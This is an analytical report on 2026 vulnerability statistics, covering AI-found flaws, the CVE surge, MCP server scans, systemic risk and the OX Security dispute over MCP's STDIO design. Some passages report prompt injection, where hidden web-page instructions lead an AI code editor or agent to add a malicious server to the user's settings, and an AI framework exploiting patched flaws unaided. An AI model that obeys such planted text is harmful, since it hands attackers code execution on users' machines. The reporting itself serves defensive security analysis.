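VulnCheck found no evidence that AI-discovered flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited than other flaws. It was testing a fear among some security researchers that attackers would exploit large numbers of the flaws companies were finding with AI. VulnCheck combined a list of AI-discovered flaws from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with its own list of CVEs that credit Anthropic. Of the 1,061 flaws, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed exploitation, compared with 1.4% of all CVEs.

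Fourteen exploited flaws are too few for a precise estimate. If the 1,061 flaws were a random sample of AI-discovered flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the share exploited would run from about 0.8% to 2.2%. That range would be consistent with AI-found flaws being exploited at anywhere from a little over half to about one and a half times the general rate. For Anthropic's Project Glasswing alone, VulnCheck found one exploited flaw among 126 CVEs, which gives an interval of about 0.1% to 4.4%.

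The 1.4% is also the wrong figure to compare with, because nearly a third of the KEVs behind it concern CVEs more than a year old. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) dates all 1,061 flaws to the first half of 2026, although VulnCheck's own report gives no dates for them. If CyberScoop is right, the fair comparison is with other flaws published in the same six months. Based on VulnCheck's figures, the exploitation rate for those flaws is somewhere between 0.5% and 1%. The lower figure counts only cases within a month of publication, and the higher one counts every case within a year. The AI-found flaws would then have been exploited somewhat more often than others of the same age, though the interval is wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

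AI-found flaws also had less time to attract attackers. CyberScoop notes that Glasswing started only in April, and Microsoft's and OpenAI's programmes in May. VulnCheck's data rule out a large wave of attacks on these flaws by mid-2026, but they cannot show that these flaws are no more attractive to attackers than others.

The data are even less informative about attackers who use AI to find flaws. The count of 1,061 includes only flaws that someone publicly credited to AI, and a criminal who finds a flaw has no reason to claim credit.

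### Google's analysis

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, which covers January 2025 to August 2026 and uses a much smaller set of exploited flaws. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

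| | VulnCheck | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Jan–Jun 2026 | Jan–Aug 2026 |
| Exploited flaws | 495 | 141 |
| Which CVEs count | Any age | Those disclosed in 2026 |
| Exploited flaws as a share of CVEs | 1.4% | 0.23% |
| Growth | 10% on the previous half-year | From 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 |
| Exploited flaws in AI products | 28 | "Only a handful" |

VulnCheck's percentage is six times Google's, but much of the gap comes from VulnCheck's older CVEs. Counting only flaws exploited within a month of publication lowers VulnCheck's figure to about 0.5%, roughly twice Google's. The rest of the gap could easily come from VulnCheck's wider range of sources, which include the WordPress specialists. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in an earlier study of zero-days that its data might not reflect all exploitation and that the numbers could change as past incidents were discovered.

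Google's growth figure is much higher than VulnCheck's, though lower than some coverage suggests. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a rise from 10.5 to 18 a month, which is about 70%, although a subheading puts it at "almost 100%". Google's figures also include two summer months that VulnCheck's do not. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that zero-days alone jumped to 22 in August.

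Both studies point to faster use of flaws that are already public. Google's count of zero-days rose only from an average of eight a month to 11, so the other exploited flaws must have risen from two or three a month to about seven. VulnCheck described early exploitation as steady, with roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. That total combines flaws exploited on or before the day of publication, whose share of KEVs fell, with flaws exploited in the month afterwards. For the second group, VulnCheck's chart appears to show 80 flaws in all of 2025 and 75 in the first half of 2026, which would mean the rate nearly doubled.

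Google's researchers raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to study patches and published attack code. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google and Mandiant had found one AI framework exploiting patched flaws without human input. This finding shows that attackers can automate such work, but not how much of the increase AI caused.

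Google gives a reason to expect attackers to take more interest in flaws found by AI. Half of those it identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google also rated 58% of AI-found flaws medium-risk and 39% low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws. About 3% of each group was rated higher. Google attributes much of this pattern to researchers using AI to examine critical systems.

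Google's main example is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers used it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven days. Mascellino notes that Google treats such cases as an early indicator, not an established trend. VulnCheck's 14 cases don't support a much stronger conclusion.

The studies conflict most clearly on AI products. Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software disclosed in 2026 and has confirmed exploitation of only a handful. VulnCheck's list of Langflow flaws alone includes nine with 2026 CVE numbers. Google may require stronger evidence than an attack on a decoy, or may not run decoys for these tools. Either would mean its count omits some flaws that attackers have tried to exploit, while VulnCheck's count may include flaws that have not harmed anyone.

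### Forecasting attacks with EPSS

Unlike KEV lists, which record past exploitation, EPSS scores forecast how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes the scores and updates them daily. A statistical model trained on past attacks calculates them from information such as the type of flaw, its age, the vendor and whether attack code is public. A company with thousands of unpatched flaws can use the scores to decide which to fix first.

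Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, a security firm's review of AI products, gives scores for some of the flaws in this section. Flowise's CVE-2025-59528 scores 90%, and Langflow's CVE-2025-3248 scores 100%. Attackers were already known to have used both, so these scores reflect evidence that a KEV list already provided. Two other Langflow flaws on CISA's list, CVE-2026-55255 and CVE-2026-9198, score only 29% and 17%. The low scores may still be correct, since attackers who used a flaw last month may not use it next month, but a company that patched only flaws above 50% would have left both unpatched.

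This kind of model has few past attacks on new AI products to learn from, and the sensors that supply its data may miss attacks on unfamiliar programs. Prompt injection, for example, can look like ordinary text in network traffic. A high score is therefore a good reason to patch quickly, but a low score for a new agent is weak evidence that attackers will leave it alone. The three OpenClaw flaws that Expel puts first score 8%, 5% and 2%, although VulnCheck already counts OpenClaw among the exploited products.

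Expel also reports that 4.2% of AI-related CVEs have evidence of exploitation, three times VulnCheck's ratio for all software. But Expel accepts proofs of concept and EPSS scores, which are forecasts, as evidence, so a CVE can count without a known attack. Its table lists exactly three such flaws for nine of the ten products and six for Langflow, for a total of 33 out of 770 CVEs, or 4.3%. If that is where the 4.2% comes from, the figure mostly reflects Expel's decision to feature three flaws per product.

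## Growth, search effort and the missing denominator

The share of CVEs with known exploitation fell in 2026 largely because the number of CVEs rose so fast. That number depends on how hard people look for flaws and what they do with the ones they find, as well as on how secure software is, so the rise alone doesn't show that software became less secure.

### Four factors in every count

A flaw enters the CVE catalogue only if somebody finds it, reports it, and a CNA records it. The expected count is therefore a product:

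Expected count = flaws present × share found × share reported × share recorded

Each share applies only to the flaws that got through the step before. The numbers below are invented and describe the same collection of software in two successive years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 10,000 | 8,000 | × 0.8 |
| Share found | 5% | 12.5% | × 2.5 |
| Share of those reported | 60% | 60% | × 1 |
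| Share of those recorded | 50% | 75% | × 1.5 |
| CVE records | 150 | 450 | × 3 |

The software has a fifth fewer flaws in the second year, yet the tally triples. Developers also hear about 600 flaws instead of 300, so they can fix more of them. The last row would look the same if the number of flaws had tripled and nothing else had changed. Conversely, if researchers lose interest in a product, its tally may fall while its code gets worse.

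The formula assumes one record per flaw. CNAs sometimes assign several CVE numbers to the same flaw, or assign a number to a bug that is not a vulnerability, which inflates the count.

The number of flaws present in established software usually changes slowly, because most of the code is years old. MCP, by contrast, had almost no servers at the end of 2024, and *Hunt Them All*, a Trend Micro study by Oliveira and Fiser, analysed more than 19,000 repositories of server code that had appeared within months. A rising count of MCP flaws could therefore reflect more software, more searching or both.

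### The 2026 surge

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Register that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by the afternoon of 13 November. The public counter CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Epoch AI's monthly totals, which come from the CVE Program's files, add up to 100,928 by 21 November. At November's rate of about 575 a day, that total would have passed 100,000 around 19 November, six days after VulnCheck's.

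Epoch AI and FIRST also disagree about 2025, with totals of 47,801 and 49,972 respectively. They may treat withdrawn records differently or have taken their data at different times. This gap is small compared with the growth in 2026, but estimates of that growth vary more. Google's researchers counted roughly twice as many disclosures in August as in January, 10,740 against 5,045, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Epoch AI's monthly count nearly tripled over the same period, from 4,275 to 12,252.

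The annual totals hide how late in the year most of the growth came. Epoch AI's figures for selected months show this:

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1.0 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 1.5 |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 1.7 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,757 | 2.6 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,924 | 3.5 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,004 | 4.0 |

The share of flaws scored high or critical rose from 41% in October 2025 to 50% a year later. Judging by these scores, the extra records were not mainly minor.

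### FIRST's forecast

On 11 February, FIRST (2026) forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was 28 short of 50,000, the top of FIRST's range for that year. The forecasters then switched to a model that gave high totals more probability, and called 70,000 to 100,000 CVEs "entirely possible".

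By Epoch AI's count, the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed FIRST's median forecast in the first week of September and was 70% above it on 21 November. The total was still within the forecast interval, but this is a weak test because the interval is so wide. Its lower end would have required a fall of more than a third from 2025. The total may also exceed the upper end, which it would pass around 20 December at November's rate. FIRST's medians for 2027 and 2028 (51,018 and 53,289) are both below the number of CVEs already published by the end of August 2026.

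FIRST based the forecast on past CVE records and publication trends. Such a model works well as long as people find, report and record flaws much as they did before. It cannot predict a new search method or a CNA's decision to assign CVE IDs to thousands of existing advisories.

In May, Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) put CVE publications 46% above FIRST's forecast. But it gives that forecast as 43,757 for the year, not the median of 59,427 that FIRST announced, and does not explain the difference. Spread over the year in the same proportions as the lower figure, FIRST's median implies about 18,800 CVEs by the end of April. The actual total was 20,293, about 8% more, so most of the forecast's error came after April.

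Gamblin revised his forecast to 65,632 CVEs for the year, but Epoch AI's total passed that number in September. His revised forecast for October was 5,784, about a third of the actual figure.

### More records of the same flaws

Gamblin's explanation for the early months is stronger than his forecast. GitHub assigned 785 CVE numbers in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. It had expanded its staff and was giving CVE numbers to advisories that previously had only a GHSA. VulnCheck went from 26 to 837. The two CNAs' combined increase of 4,339 records almost equals the net rise in Epoch AI's totals for all CNAs (4,324). Changes at the other CNAs roughly cancelled out. For example, Patchstack published 1,391 fewer records and the vulnerability database VulDB published 791 more.

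This growth came largely from the last factor in the formula. A flaw that GitHub described in 2024 but gave a CVE number in 2026 adds to the 2026 count, although neither the flaw nor its discovery is new. Gamblin does not report how many of GitHub's 4,313 records were of this kind, but comparing the dates of the advisories and the CVE records would show it. VulnCheck's share also includes much of OpenClaw's burst of records, which described new flaws.

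A similar jump occurred two years earlier, in 2024, when the Linux kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers. Epoch AI's total for that year was about 40% higher than in 2023, a rise of some 11,400 records. The thousands of bug fixes that the Linux project numbered explain a substantial part of the increase, but perhaps not most of it.

The kernel team assigns CVE numbers to so many fixes on purpose. Its policy, quoted in the forum thread *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, is to be "overly cautious" and assign a number to any bug fix the team identifies, because developers often cannot tell when they fix a bug whether someone could exploit it. Jericho (2026) argues in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* that the team therefore knows some of its records do not describe vulnerabilities. The team also tends to publish nothing for days or weeks and then release a large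 batch, which can produce a spike in a daily chart.

The kernel maintainer who posts as gregkh instead faults other vendors, suggesting that they report only the flaws they "feel like submitting". His list of CVEs by vendor for the first half of the year has 2,308 for Linux and 843 for Microsoft. Both complaints may be justified, since Linux may assign CVEs to harmless bugs while companies leave out real flaws. In either case, the two counts don't show which software is safer.

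Such changes also complicate long-term comparisons. Jericho reports that the number of CVEs fell by 591 from 2021 to 2022, whereas Epoch AI's figures show a rise of nearly 4,800. Epoch AI counts each record in the year it was published, while Jericho may have used the year in the CVE number, which can be earlier.

### Epoch AI's 21 organisations

Epoch AI publishes a narrower series that counts only high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 organisations, to avoid what it calls "noisy submissions from less reputable sources". The organisations are 17 large vendors, such as Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, and four open-source projects (Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL). Each has published at least 50 CVEs since 2020.

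The restriction also removes most of the records that Gamblin blamed for the early growth. VulnCheck is not among the 21, and GitHub's records count only if they concern its own products, but Linux is still included.

For severity, Epoch AI uses the score from the CNA that assigned the CVE number, or a third party's score if the CNA gave none. When a record has scores under several versions of CVSS, Epoch AI prefers version 4.0. Using CNA scores avoids relying on NIST's shrinking supply, but the resulting data mix CVSS versions, which can place the same flaw in different severity bands. A vendor that switched to version 4.0 could change its number of severe flaws without finding more or fewer flaws.

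In June 2026 the 21 organisations published around 1,550 high and critical CVEs, more than three times the monthly record set before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. The figure rose to about 2,500 in July.

These figures change after publication as CNAs amend and score their records. Epoch AI first put the pre-Mythos record at about 440 and later raised it to about 490. July's total is 5.1 times the revised record and 5.7 times the original one. Any quotation of the series therefore needs an access date, especially for recent months, where scoring may still be incomplete.

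Poleg, in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, counts vulnerabilities from the same organisations except Amazon and gets 2,363 for July, compared with 433 a year earlier. Poleg also uses the vendors' own scores, because the NVD rates roughly the same number of records each month, so a chart based on its scores would stay nearly flat however many flaws the vendors published. The two series agree closely, but they use the same records, so Poleg's series is a check on the calculation rather than independent evidence.

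### What the timing shows about AI

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and started its own programme for selected partners on 7 May. The steepest growth in CVEs came after these dates, including among vendors whose numbering Gamblin's explanation does not cover. It is much more likely that people found and reported more flaws in those vendors' products than that the number of flaws increased fivefold in a year, and AI is the obvious candidate for the cause.

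We cannot tell from the dates alone how much of the rise AI caused. Poleg points out that counts were already climbing in February and March, before Mythos was announced. AI could still have caused that increase, since Anthropic's staff used Mythos before the announcement. CVE dates are also publication dates. A vendor may hold a record back for weeks until a fix is ready, and only 8.1% of the CVEs in Gamblin's data were published at weekends.

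Mozilla's CVE count rose by much less than the number of bugs found in Firefox. According to Gamblin, Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148 and 271 older bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla published 176 CVEs from January to April, up from 73 a year earlier. Even if AI had found every flaw behind those 176 CVEs, at least 117 of the 293 findings had no CVE of their own by the end of April. Mozilla may have grouped several findings under one CVE, judged some not to be vulnerabilities or still had records to publish.

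Josh Bressers, who had joined VulnCheck by November, told The Register that AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing", according to Cornelißen. From public credits, VulnCheck could identify only 1,061 flaws as AI-found by mid-year, equal to about 3% of the CVEs published in the first half. That is a minimum, because nobody has to mention AI in a credit, and much of the growth came after mid-year. Bressers may well be right, but his estimate is based on what VulnCheck sees in its work, and nobody has published a count that confirms it.

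Epoch AI adds that interest in finding bugs may have grown at the same time as the ability to find them. This matters more for judging how good AI models are at finding bugs than for judging whether software has become less secure, since greater interest and greater ability both raise the share of flaws found. In SecurityBrief US, Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, attributes the change to a transformed "collective ability to find flaws" and not to worse software.

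AI could also increase the number of flaws present, because developers use it to write code. Oliveira and Fiser found signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the MCP repositories where they had confirmed an exploitable flaw, compared with an estimate of at least 20% of all the repositories they studied. The comparison is weak, because the 20% is a deliberately cautious minimum and the two figures may not rest on the same signs. One of the signs, unused import statements, appeared in 50.3% of all the repositories.

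The surge in reports is also changing the other two factors. On 26 October, the curl project began asking people to report flaws of low and medium severity publicly on GitHub, keeping its private channel for serious ones. Daniel Stenberg attributed the change to the surge, which was due in large part to researchers using AI tools. More than 90% of reports in recent years had been below high severity. More organisations can also issue CVE numbers now, which Zero Day Clock gives as one reason it does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of CVEs.

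Measuring the share of flaws found would require data on search effort. Fisheries scientists often divide a catch by the hours of fishing, because a large catch may come from more boats rather than more fish. Security researchers publish the flaws they find but seldom report how many hours or how much computing they used, or which programs they examined without finding anything. Without that information, the causes of the 2026 rise can't be settled, but GitHub and VulnCheck appear to have caused most of the net rise in the first four months by recording more flaws. AI-assisted searching probably caused much of the larger rise that followed.

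### What to divide by

A count of flaws also needs a measure of how much software or use there was. The usual choices answer different questions.

| Denominator | What it can help to estimate | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Servers or repositories | How often developers make a mistake | An abandoned project counts as much as a popular one |
| Downloads | Whether interest in a package is growing | One machine can download a package many times |
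| Installations | How many copies attackers could target | Outsiders can see only those on the public internet |
| Users | How many people could lose data | Often only the operator knows the number |

Trend Micro also counted 95 CVEs for MCP servers in 2025. That is five per 1,000 if divided by the 19,000 repositories, or nearly 14 per 1,000 if divided by the roughly 7,000 servers in Backslash Security's database. Neither rate is an estimate of how many servers have flaws, because nobody has examined most of them closely enough to request a CVE number.

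The number of repositories is also a poor measure of use. Oliveira and Fiser wondered whether MCP servers now outnumbered their users. Among the 68 repositories in which they confirmed an exploitable flaw, one that connects AI models to the 3D program Blender had 13,936 recorded events on GitHub, such as code changes and comments. The next most active had 887. Counting repositories gives the Blender server the same weight as each of the others, but if activity is a rough guide to use, it may matter more than all of them combined.

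### Scans of MCP servers

A prevalence scan runs the same test on every server in a sample, which avoids the problem of uneven searching. The results for MCP still range from a few per cent to 86%, mainly because the tests differ from scan to scan.

The security firm Endor Labs examined 2,614 MCP implementations and found that 82% used file operations prone to path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. Writers often misquote this as 82% being vulnerable. A server that reads files has to use file operations, but it is vulnerable only if an attacker can influence the path and the code fails to check it properly. Anthropic's Filesystem server still opened files after its developers fixed two flaws in its path checks, so it could count towards the 82% both before and after the fix.

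*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned 222 Python repositories of MCP servers with static analysis, which examines code without running it, and matched the results to a standard list of software weaknesses. It found at least one weakness in 191 repositories (86.0%). The paper defines a weakness as a mistake that could make software vulnerable under the right conditions, so the count can include repositories where no attack would work.

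Such a figure also depends on the number of checks, because it counts every repository with "at least one" finding. Suppose a tool runs 100 independent checks and each wrongly flags 2% of sound repositories. A sound repository would have a 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, chance of passing them all, so the tool would flag about 87% of sound repositories. These numbers are invented and do not describe Kumar and colleagues' error rate, but they show why a reader needs to know how often a scan's findings are wrong.

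Equixly, another security firm, reported command injection in 43% of the MCP servers it tested. Writers in early 2026 also quoted a figure of 43% for MCP's CVEs, but that was a share of known flaws, not of servers. A list of CVEs cannot show what proportion of servers are affected.

Oliveira and Fiser did the most to separate real flaws from false alarms. An AI agent flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities in about 19,000 repositories, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers had another AI model check a random sample of 2,287, and it kept 438. Oliveira and Fiser reviewed those by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

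Most of the 438 failed the manual review because the model had ignored the context. For instance, it reported that an attacker could write to a database through a server that already allowed users to do so. The researchers chose not to count missing authentication, because most MCP servers have none, but the model reported it anyway in 17% of cases. A team that counted missing authentication as a flaw would have reached a far higher figure from the same code.

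From the 93 confirmed cases, Oliveira and Fiser estimate that 600 to 1,650 repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) contain exploitable flaws, with a central estimate of about 770. They got 770 by multiplying 19,000 by 4.1%, but the 4.1% is a share of flagged findings, not of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 findings they sampled from gives about 610 flaws.

The number of affected repositories is lower still, because some have more than one flaw. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories, and the sample contained about 15% of the findings:

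68 / (2,287 / 15,000) ≈ 450

That is about 2.3% of the repositories, probably a slight overestimate because a repository with several flaws had several chances to enter the sample. But the checking model may have discarded real flaws. If it discarded 40% of them, the most that Oliveira and Fiser allow for, the figure rises to about 740 repositories, or 3.9%. Neither estimate includes flaws that the first agent never flagged.

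| Scan | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python repositories | At least one weakness found by static analysis | 86% |
| Endor Labs | 2,614 implementations | Use of file operations prone to path traversal | 82% |
| Equixly | Servers the firm tested | Command injection | 43% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | Flaws that people confirmed in a sample, scaled up | 3.1–8.6% as published; about 2–4% recalculated |

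Most readers want to know how many MCP servers an attacker could exploit, and Oliveira and Fiser's method is the most relevant of the four to that question. Their figure of a few per cent is closer to a minimum than a best estimate, because the first agent may have missed some cases. The results from Endor Labs and Kumar and colleagues are more useful to developers deciding which code to review.

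### Downloads and exposed servers

Reports on flaws in popular packages often give a download count. Maheshwar, for example, cited more than 437,000 downloads for mcp-remote. These counts are easy to get because package registries publish them, but they can be much higher or lower than the number of people at risk.

Automated tests may download the same package every time a developer changes a line of code, so one team can account for thousands of downloads. A company can also download a package once, store a copy and install it on every employee's computer. Registries usually cannot tell whether anyone ran the program after downloading it. A download total may also include downloads of versions from before the flaw existed or after it was fixed, and downloads by people who uninstalled the package the same day.

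Running the vulnerable version does not always expose a user to attack, either. Most users of mcp-remote may never have made the kind of connection the attack required. The 437,000 downloads therefore show that the package was popular enough for the flaw to matter, but not that 437,000 users were exposed.

Internet scans, such as VulnCheck's count of Flowise installations, come closer to measuring exposure because they find running programs that strangers can reach. A better count would include only installations running a vulnerable version, exclude decoys, and include a server only once even if several addresses lead to it.

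Scans of this kind miss many MCP servers because a server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates directly with the AI application has no public address. An attacker can still reach it indirectly. Oliveira and Fiser describe a case in which someone takes over the service that relays requests to an AI model, redirects the requests to a malicious model, and uses that model's replies to exploit a flawed local server. Counting the computers open to this attack would require data from inside the companies and homes where they run.

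## What incident counts say about systemic risk

A count of exposed computers treats each one as a separate target. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads, or that many systems fail together because they share a component. It depends on the links between systems, which breach lists and CVE counts rarely record.

### Two ways for many systems to fail

A list of ten breaches doesn't show whether ten attackers acted separately or one break-in led to the other nine. Break-ins spread when an attacker finds access keys in one project and uses them to break into others. How far they spread depends on R, the average number of further break-ins each one directly causes. If R is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and the expected total, including the first break-in, is 1 / (1 − R), which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the chain can keep growing until the attacker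 runs out of targets or someone intervenes.

When companies share a component, a single failure can affect all of them at once without spreading from one to another. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of being compromised in any year. If they use unrelated software, about ten are compromised in a typical year, and more than 20 are compromised in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose they all depend on one library, which has a 1% chance of being compromised in any year. In most years nothing happens, but about once a century all 1,000 companies are compromised at once. The long-run average is ten compromised companies a year in both cases, but a list with one row per attack would gain about ten rows a year in the first case and one row a century in the second.

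Most real software lies between these extremes. If n companies each have a probability p of compromise, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the yearly number of victims is:

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If 1,000 companies each have a 1% risk of an incident, the average count is ten. The standard deviation of that count is about 3 if the companies are independent, but about 32 if the correlation between them is only 0.1. Nobody can estimate the correlation from a total unless the compiler has also recorded which incidents had a common cause.

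A flaw gets one CVE record whether it is in a hobby project or in a library that thousands of packages depend on, and its base severity score does not account for the number of users.

### The argument from rising counts

The argument that rising incident counts are a sign of systemic danger has five premises, and each needs a different kind of evidence. People who make the argument usually leave some of the premises unstated.

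| Premise | What bears on it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws are rising | CVE records and advisories | Strong |
| The number of flaws is rising | Prevalence scans that repeat the same test | Weak |
| Attackers will use the flaws | KEV lists | Moderate, for a small share of flaws |
| Many victims will fall together | Dependency data; none of the usual tallies | Very weak |
| The damage will be large | Records of losses | Very weak |

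CVE publications more than doubled in 2026, but much of that rise could have come from people searching harder for flaws and assigning CVE numbers to more of them. MCP software has grown so much since late 2024 that it must contain more flaws in total. Researchers would have to repeat an earlier scan with the same test to show that the average server has become less secure.

KEV lists show that attackers exploit flaws in AI products. VulnCheck added 28 such flaws to its list in the first half of 2026. These entries are good evidence of a threat to the affected products, but we can infer little from them about the thousands of flaws with no known exploitation.

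The usual tallies give almost no evidence about the last two premises. The 12 exploited Langflow flaws could have affected 12 separate groups of victims or the same servers 12 times. Orca's archive had 127 records with confirmed harm, but each record counts once, whether the harm was an afternoon of lost work or a bankruptcy.

The conclusion could still be true despite the weak argument for it. Systemic risk can be high while the number of flaws is falling, because an attacker needs only one way into a widely used component.

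### The STDIO dispute

The official SDKs are an obvious shared component in MCP software. When a server runs on the user's computer, the client usually communicates with it through STDIO (standard input and output), the channels that local programs use to exchange text. The client has to start the server first, so the developer gives the SDK a command, which the SDK passes to the operating system.

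In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this design a systemic vulnerability. The SDK runs the command without first checking that it starts an MCP server. If the command starts something else, the SDK returns an error, but by then the command has run. This is harmless if the developer wrote the command, but some developers let users enter it on a settings page. Anyone who can reach that page can then run programs on the machine.

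OX Security found the problem in several forms, which its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes product by product. Some products had open settings pages of this kind. Upsonic and Flowise accepted only approved commands, but an attacker could use an approved command to start another. In AI code editors, hidden instructions on a web page could make the model add a malicious server to the user's settings. DocsGPT and LettaAI did not offer STDIO on their settings pages but still accepted it in a request.

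OX Security mainly argues that a mistake repeated by so many separate teams should be fixed in the component they share. The technical part of *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* suggests that developers either list the permitted commands in advance or set a flag acknowledging that their program will run arbitrary ones. A change in the SDKs would reach every product that updates them. Leaving the checks to each developer had already failed at Flowise. The company knew of the risk and filtered its users' input, but OX Security's researchers got past the filter in one step.

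Anthropic declined to change the design. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic's reply to the researchers: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." The wording comes from OX Security. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected", and it did not answer the outlet's request for comment. Anthropic had added advice to use STDIO adapters with caution nine days after the researchers first contacted it in January.

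VentureBeat also sets out the technical case for Anthropic's position. STDIO exists to start local programs, and anyone who can edit the settings file is assumed to have permission to run programs on that machine. If the SDK restricted the commands, it would either stop legitimate servers from starting or move the problem into the programs it did start. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats trust similarly, noting that a malicious server can already run any code once the user starts it. The policy summary does not discuss products that let strangers choose the command.

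Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, points out that Git, npm, Docker and the programming notebook Jupyter also run commands from files on disk. Jupyter's format for starting its language engines is about a decade old and almost identical to MCP's. Hirschberg, whose company ARMO sells security software, accepts that the affected products had real bugs. He thinks the flaw arises when untrusted input reaches the command, as in a 2024 Git vulnerability that let a malicious repository write to a folder of scripts Git runs automatically.

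Anthropic and Hirschberg are right that running a configured command is not a flaw in itself. In OX Security's own example of intended use, the developer hardcodes the command, which is safe. The Flowise case also counts against OX Security's proposal for an approved list of commands in the SDKs, because the company's researchers bypassed that kind of filter there.

The case for the proposed flag is stronger. Every legitimate server could still start, although some developers would have to change their code. The flag would also warn developers at the point where many had made mistakes. Some would set it without thinking, so it would prevent only some of these mistakes.

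The assumption that a person edits the settings file is also weaker than it used to be. Hirschberg acknowledges that developers designed these files for people to review, and that an AI agent can now rewrite one because of text it read on a web page. He regards this as a problem for all such tools, which is a good reason not to single out MCP, but it doesn't justify leaving MCP as it is.

### How one design became many CVE records

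OX Security's advisory corrects the April table, which gave Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number. It has since grown to cover 17 products, 12 of which have a CVE number. Three of the other five are still unnamed. The advisory also lists five CVEs that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, which OX Security traces to the same cause. One is for the MCP Inspector flaw, which may explain why PolicyLayer filed the whole disclosure under that CVE number.

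The advisory names 13 further projects whose maintainers rejected the report, including MCP itself, LangChain's MCP adapters and FastMCP, a popular toolkit for building servers. Some maintainers replied that users are meant to run code, some that developers who build on their software are responsible, and others that the code runs in a sandbox. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are also on the list because they ask the user to approve a change to the settings. Windsurf did not ask for approval, and it is the only code editor in the advisory's main list with a CVE number.

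The same design has therefore produced 17 CVE records in products that use it and none for the design itself. A CVE count would show 17 separate problems in products of very different sizes and none in the underlying kits. If a CNA had decided that there was no safe way to use the design, the CVE rules would have called for a single record, although the same number of people would have been at risk.

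### Seven thousand, 200,000 and 150 million

The three figures in the disclosure's headlines measure different things. The smallest is the closest to an observation. The blog flyingpenguin, drawing on the full report, gives it as 7,374 public servers found through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The blog also says the researchers "took over thousands of public servers", but OX Security's own articles report running commands on six live platforms. The other servers may be just as vulnerable, but a search result does not establish that. The researchers found 915 public installations of LangFlow, a product with an open settings page.

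VentureBeat describes the figure of 200,000 as an estimate extrapolated from the 7,000. That would mean about 27 vulnerable installations for each one on the public internet, and neither VentureBeat's account nor OX Security's explains where that ratio comes from. In its first announcement, OX Security wrote "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, a summary for managers, has "200K+ exposed servers", which turns an upper limit into a minimum. VentureBeat's article calls the figure an estimate near the beginning, but says at the end that the researchers "documented" 200,000 servers.

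The figure of 150 million downloads is probably the sum of the download counts for three packages. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for the official MCP Python SDK, 57 million for the AI-model gateway LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. The introduction to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* instead attributes the 150 million to the MCP SDKs in four programming languages. If the figure is the sum of the three packages, it counts some installations twice, because installing a package that depends on the Python SDK can also download the SDK.

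The 57 million total also has no stated time period. LiteLLM alone has 15 to 20 million downloads a week, enough to reach 57 million in about three or four weeks. The total may therefore be a monthly figure, but many readers will take it for the number of copies in existence.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM lets developers reach many companies' AI models through one interface, and many AI tools depend on it. On 24 March 2026, three weeks before OX Security's disclosure, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python software. Both versions collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

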